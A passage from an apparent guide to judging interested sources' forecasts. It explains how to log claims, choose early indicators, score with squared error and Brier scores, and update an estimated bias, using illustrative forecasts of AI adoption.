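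Sceptics and critics often escape suspicion. Bryan et al. (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, point out that researchers who repeat famous experiments have a career incentive to see them fail, because top journals publish failures, while successes get much less attention. Cain and Banker declare no conflicts of interest, yet their article defends experiments that Cain ran. Acemoglu has the same stake in his published productivity estimate. Cain and Banker's point about narrow ranges is still good, since anyone can check it against the experiments' designs.

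You can test a discount by imagining the opposite forecast from a source with the opposite stake. If you would subtract 0.5 points from a bank's optimistic forecast but add nothing to an equally pessimistic one from a short seller with as much to gain, you need a reason based on the two sources' records.

### How the errors show up in a forecaster's records

| Error | Sign in the records | What else could cause it |
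|---|---|---|
| Discounting too little | Adjusted figures keep missing on the side that suits the source | A baseline that errs in the same direction |
| Discounting too much | Interested sources' raw claims beat the adjusted figures | A boom that surprised everyone |
| Discounting what you could have checked | Official data confirm inputs that you marked down | Later revisions to the data |
| Uneven suspicion | You subtract more from unwelcome claims, but their sources err no more than others | Too few claims to compare |

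The last column shows why to score the baseline as well as the claim. A forecaster who recorded only adjusted figures couldn't tell whether an error came from the discount or the starting point.

### Keeping a log

A spreadsheet with one row per claim is enough. Fill in these columns before the outcome is known:

- the original claim, word for word, with its date and conditions
- the restated claim, with its unit, region and years
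- your baseline, preferably from before you read the claim
- the discount: the expected bias, how unsure you are of it, and the weight you gave the claim
- the reason for the discount, in a sentence specific enough to turn out wrong, such as "this firm assumes that customers adopt two years earlier than they do"
- the adjusted figure
- the statistic that will settle the claim, and when it comes out.

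If you change your mind, add a new row and keep the old one. Log every claim you use, not just the memorable ones.

#### Claims due in 2030 or later

A distant claim can be checked sooner with an early indicator, something that should have moved by a nearer date if the claim is on course. Goldman's ten-year period starts when half of American firms use AI, which the pension fund's forecaster assumed would happen by the end of 2030. The official figure is about 20% now, so a straight line would reach 27.5% by the end of 2027. A figure of 22% by then would be weak evidence that the period will start late, since adoption often begins slowly and then speeds up.

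An indicator is useful only if people who disagree about the claim also predict different values for the indicator. Productivity growth in 2027 is a poor choice, because both Acemoglu and Goldman's economists expect AI to have added little by then. A scorekeeper should score each indicator as a separate forecast and leave the original claim open until the date it specifies.

#### Scoring

For a numerical claim, the score is the squared error, recorded for the raw claim, the baseline and the adjusted figure. For a yes-or-no claim, it is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

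For the claim that AI agents would answer most customer service calls by 2030, the baseline was 20%, the adjusted figure was 27%, and the company's flat statement counts as 100%. If it happens, the scores are 0.64 for the baseline, 0.53 for the adjusted figure and 0 for the company. If it doesn't, they are 0.04, 0.07 and 1. The adjusted figure comes second either way, because a probability between two others can never score best on a single event. Only a series of claims can show whether the discount was any good.

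### Updating the bias after three claims

Suppose a consultancy forecasts every December what share of American firms will be using AI a year later. You expect its forecasts to be 6 percentage points too high, and your uncertainty about that bias has a standard deviation of 5 points. The noise in the forecasts and your baseline also have standard deviations of 5 points, so you give each forecast a weight of one-third. By the end of 2029, you have three results, which are invented for this example.

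| Share of firms using AI (%) | Raw claim | Baseline | Adjusted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 31 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
| End of 2028 | 32 | 29 | 28 | 33 |
| End of 2029 | 43 | 34 | 35 | 40 |
| Average error (points) | +3.0 | −4.0 | −3.7 | – |
| Average squared error | 19.7 | 18.7 | 17.0 | – |

The adjusted figures scored best, but all three were too low, partly because the baseline was too low every year and needs its own correction. The discount was also too large, because the consultancy's figures were too high by an average of 3 points, not 6.

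To update the bias, move from the old estimate towards the new average:

share of the distance = bias variance ÷ (bias variance + noise variance ÷ number of claims)

= 25 ÷ (25 + 25 ÷ 3) = 0.75

new bias = 6 + 0.75 × (3 − 6) = 3.75 points

The uncertainty about the bias falls from 5 points to 2.5. For the next forecast, you would subtract 3.75 points and give the claim a weight of 0.44 instead of 0.33.

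That is a large change to base on three results. The consultancy's errors were +7, −1 and +3, and those alone give a 95% range for its average error of about −7 to +13 points. The range includes your original 6, no bias at all, and a bias towards pessimism. A small change in one outcome would also have reversed the ranking. If the 2027 outcome had been 26% instead of 24%, the raw claims would have scored 11.7 and the adjusted figures 19.7, and you might have concluded that discounting was a mistake.

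The three errors probably aren't independent either, since one boom can push them all the same way. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, they count as only 1.5 independent claims, and the new bias is 4.2 points instead of 3.75. In the coin-jar experiment, estimators found out the true value after each of the last three rounds, but their earnings didn't improve. Cain warns that three rounds may have been too few for them to learn.

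With noise this large, estimating the average error to within 2 points would take about 24 independent claims. Logging one claim a year from each of eight consultancies would produce 24 claims in three years, but not all of them would be independent. The result would apply to one-year forecasts of adoption and would be of little use in judging the same firms' estimates of GDP in 2035.
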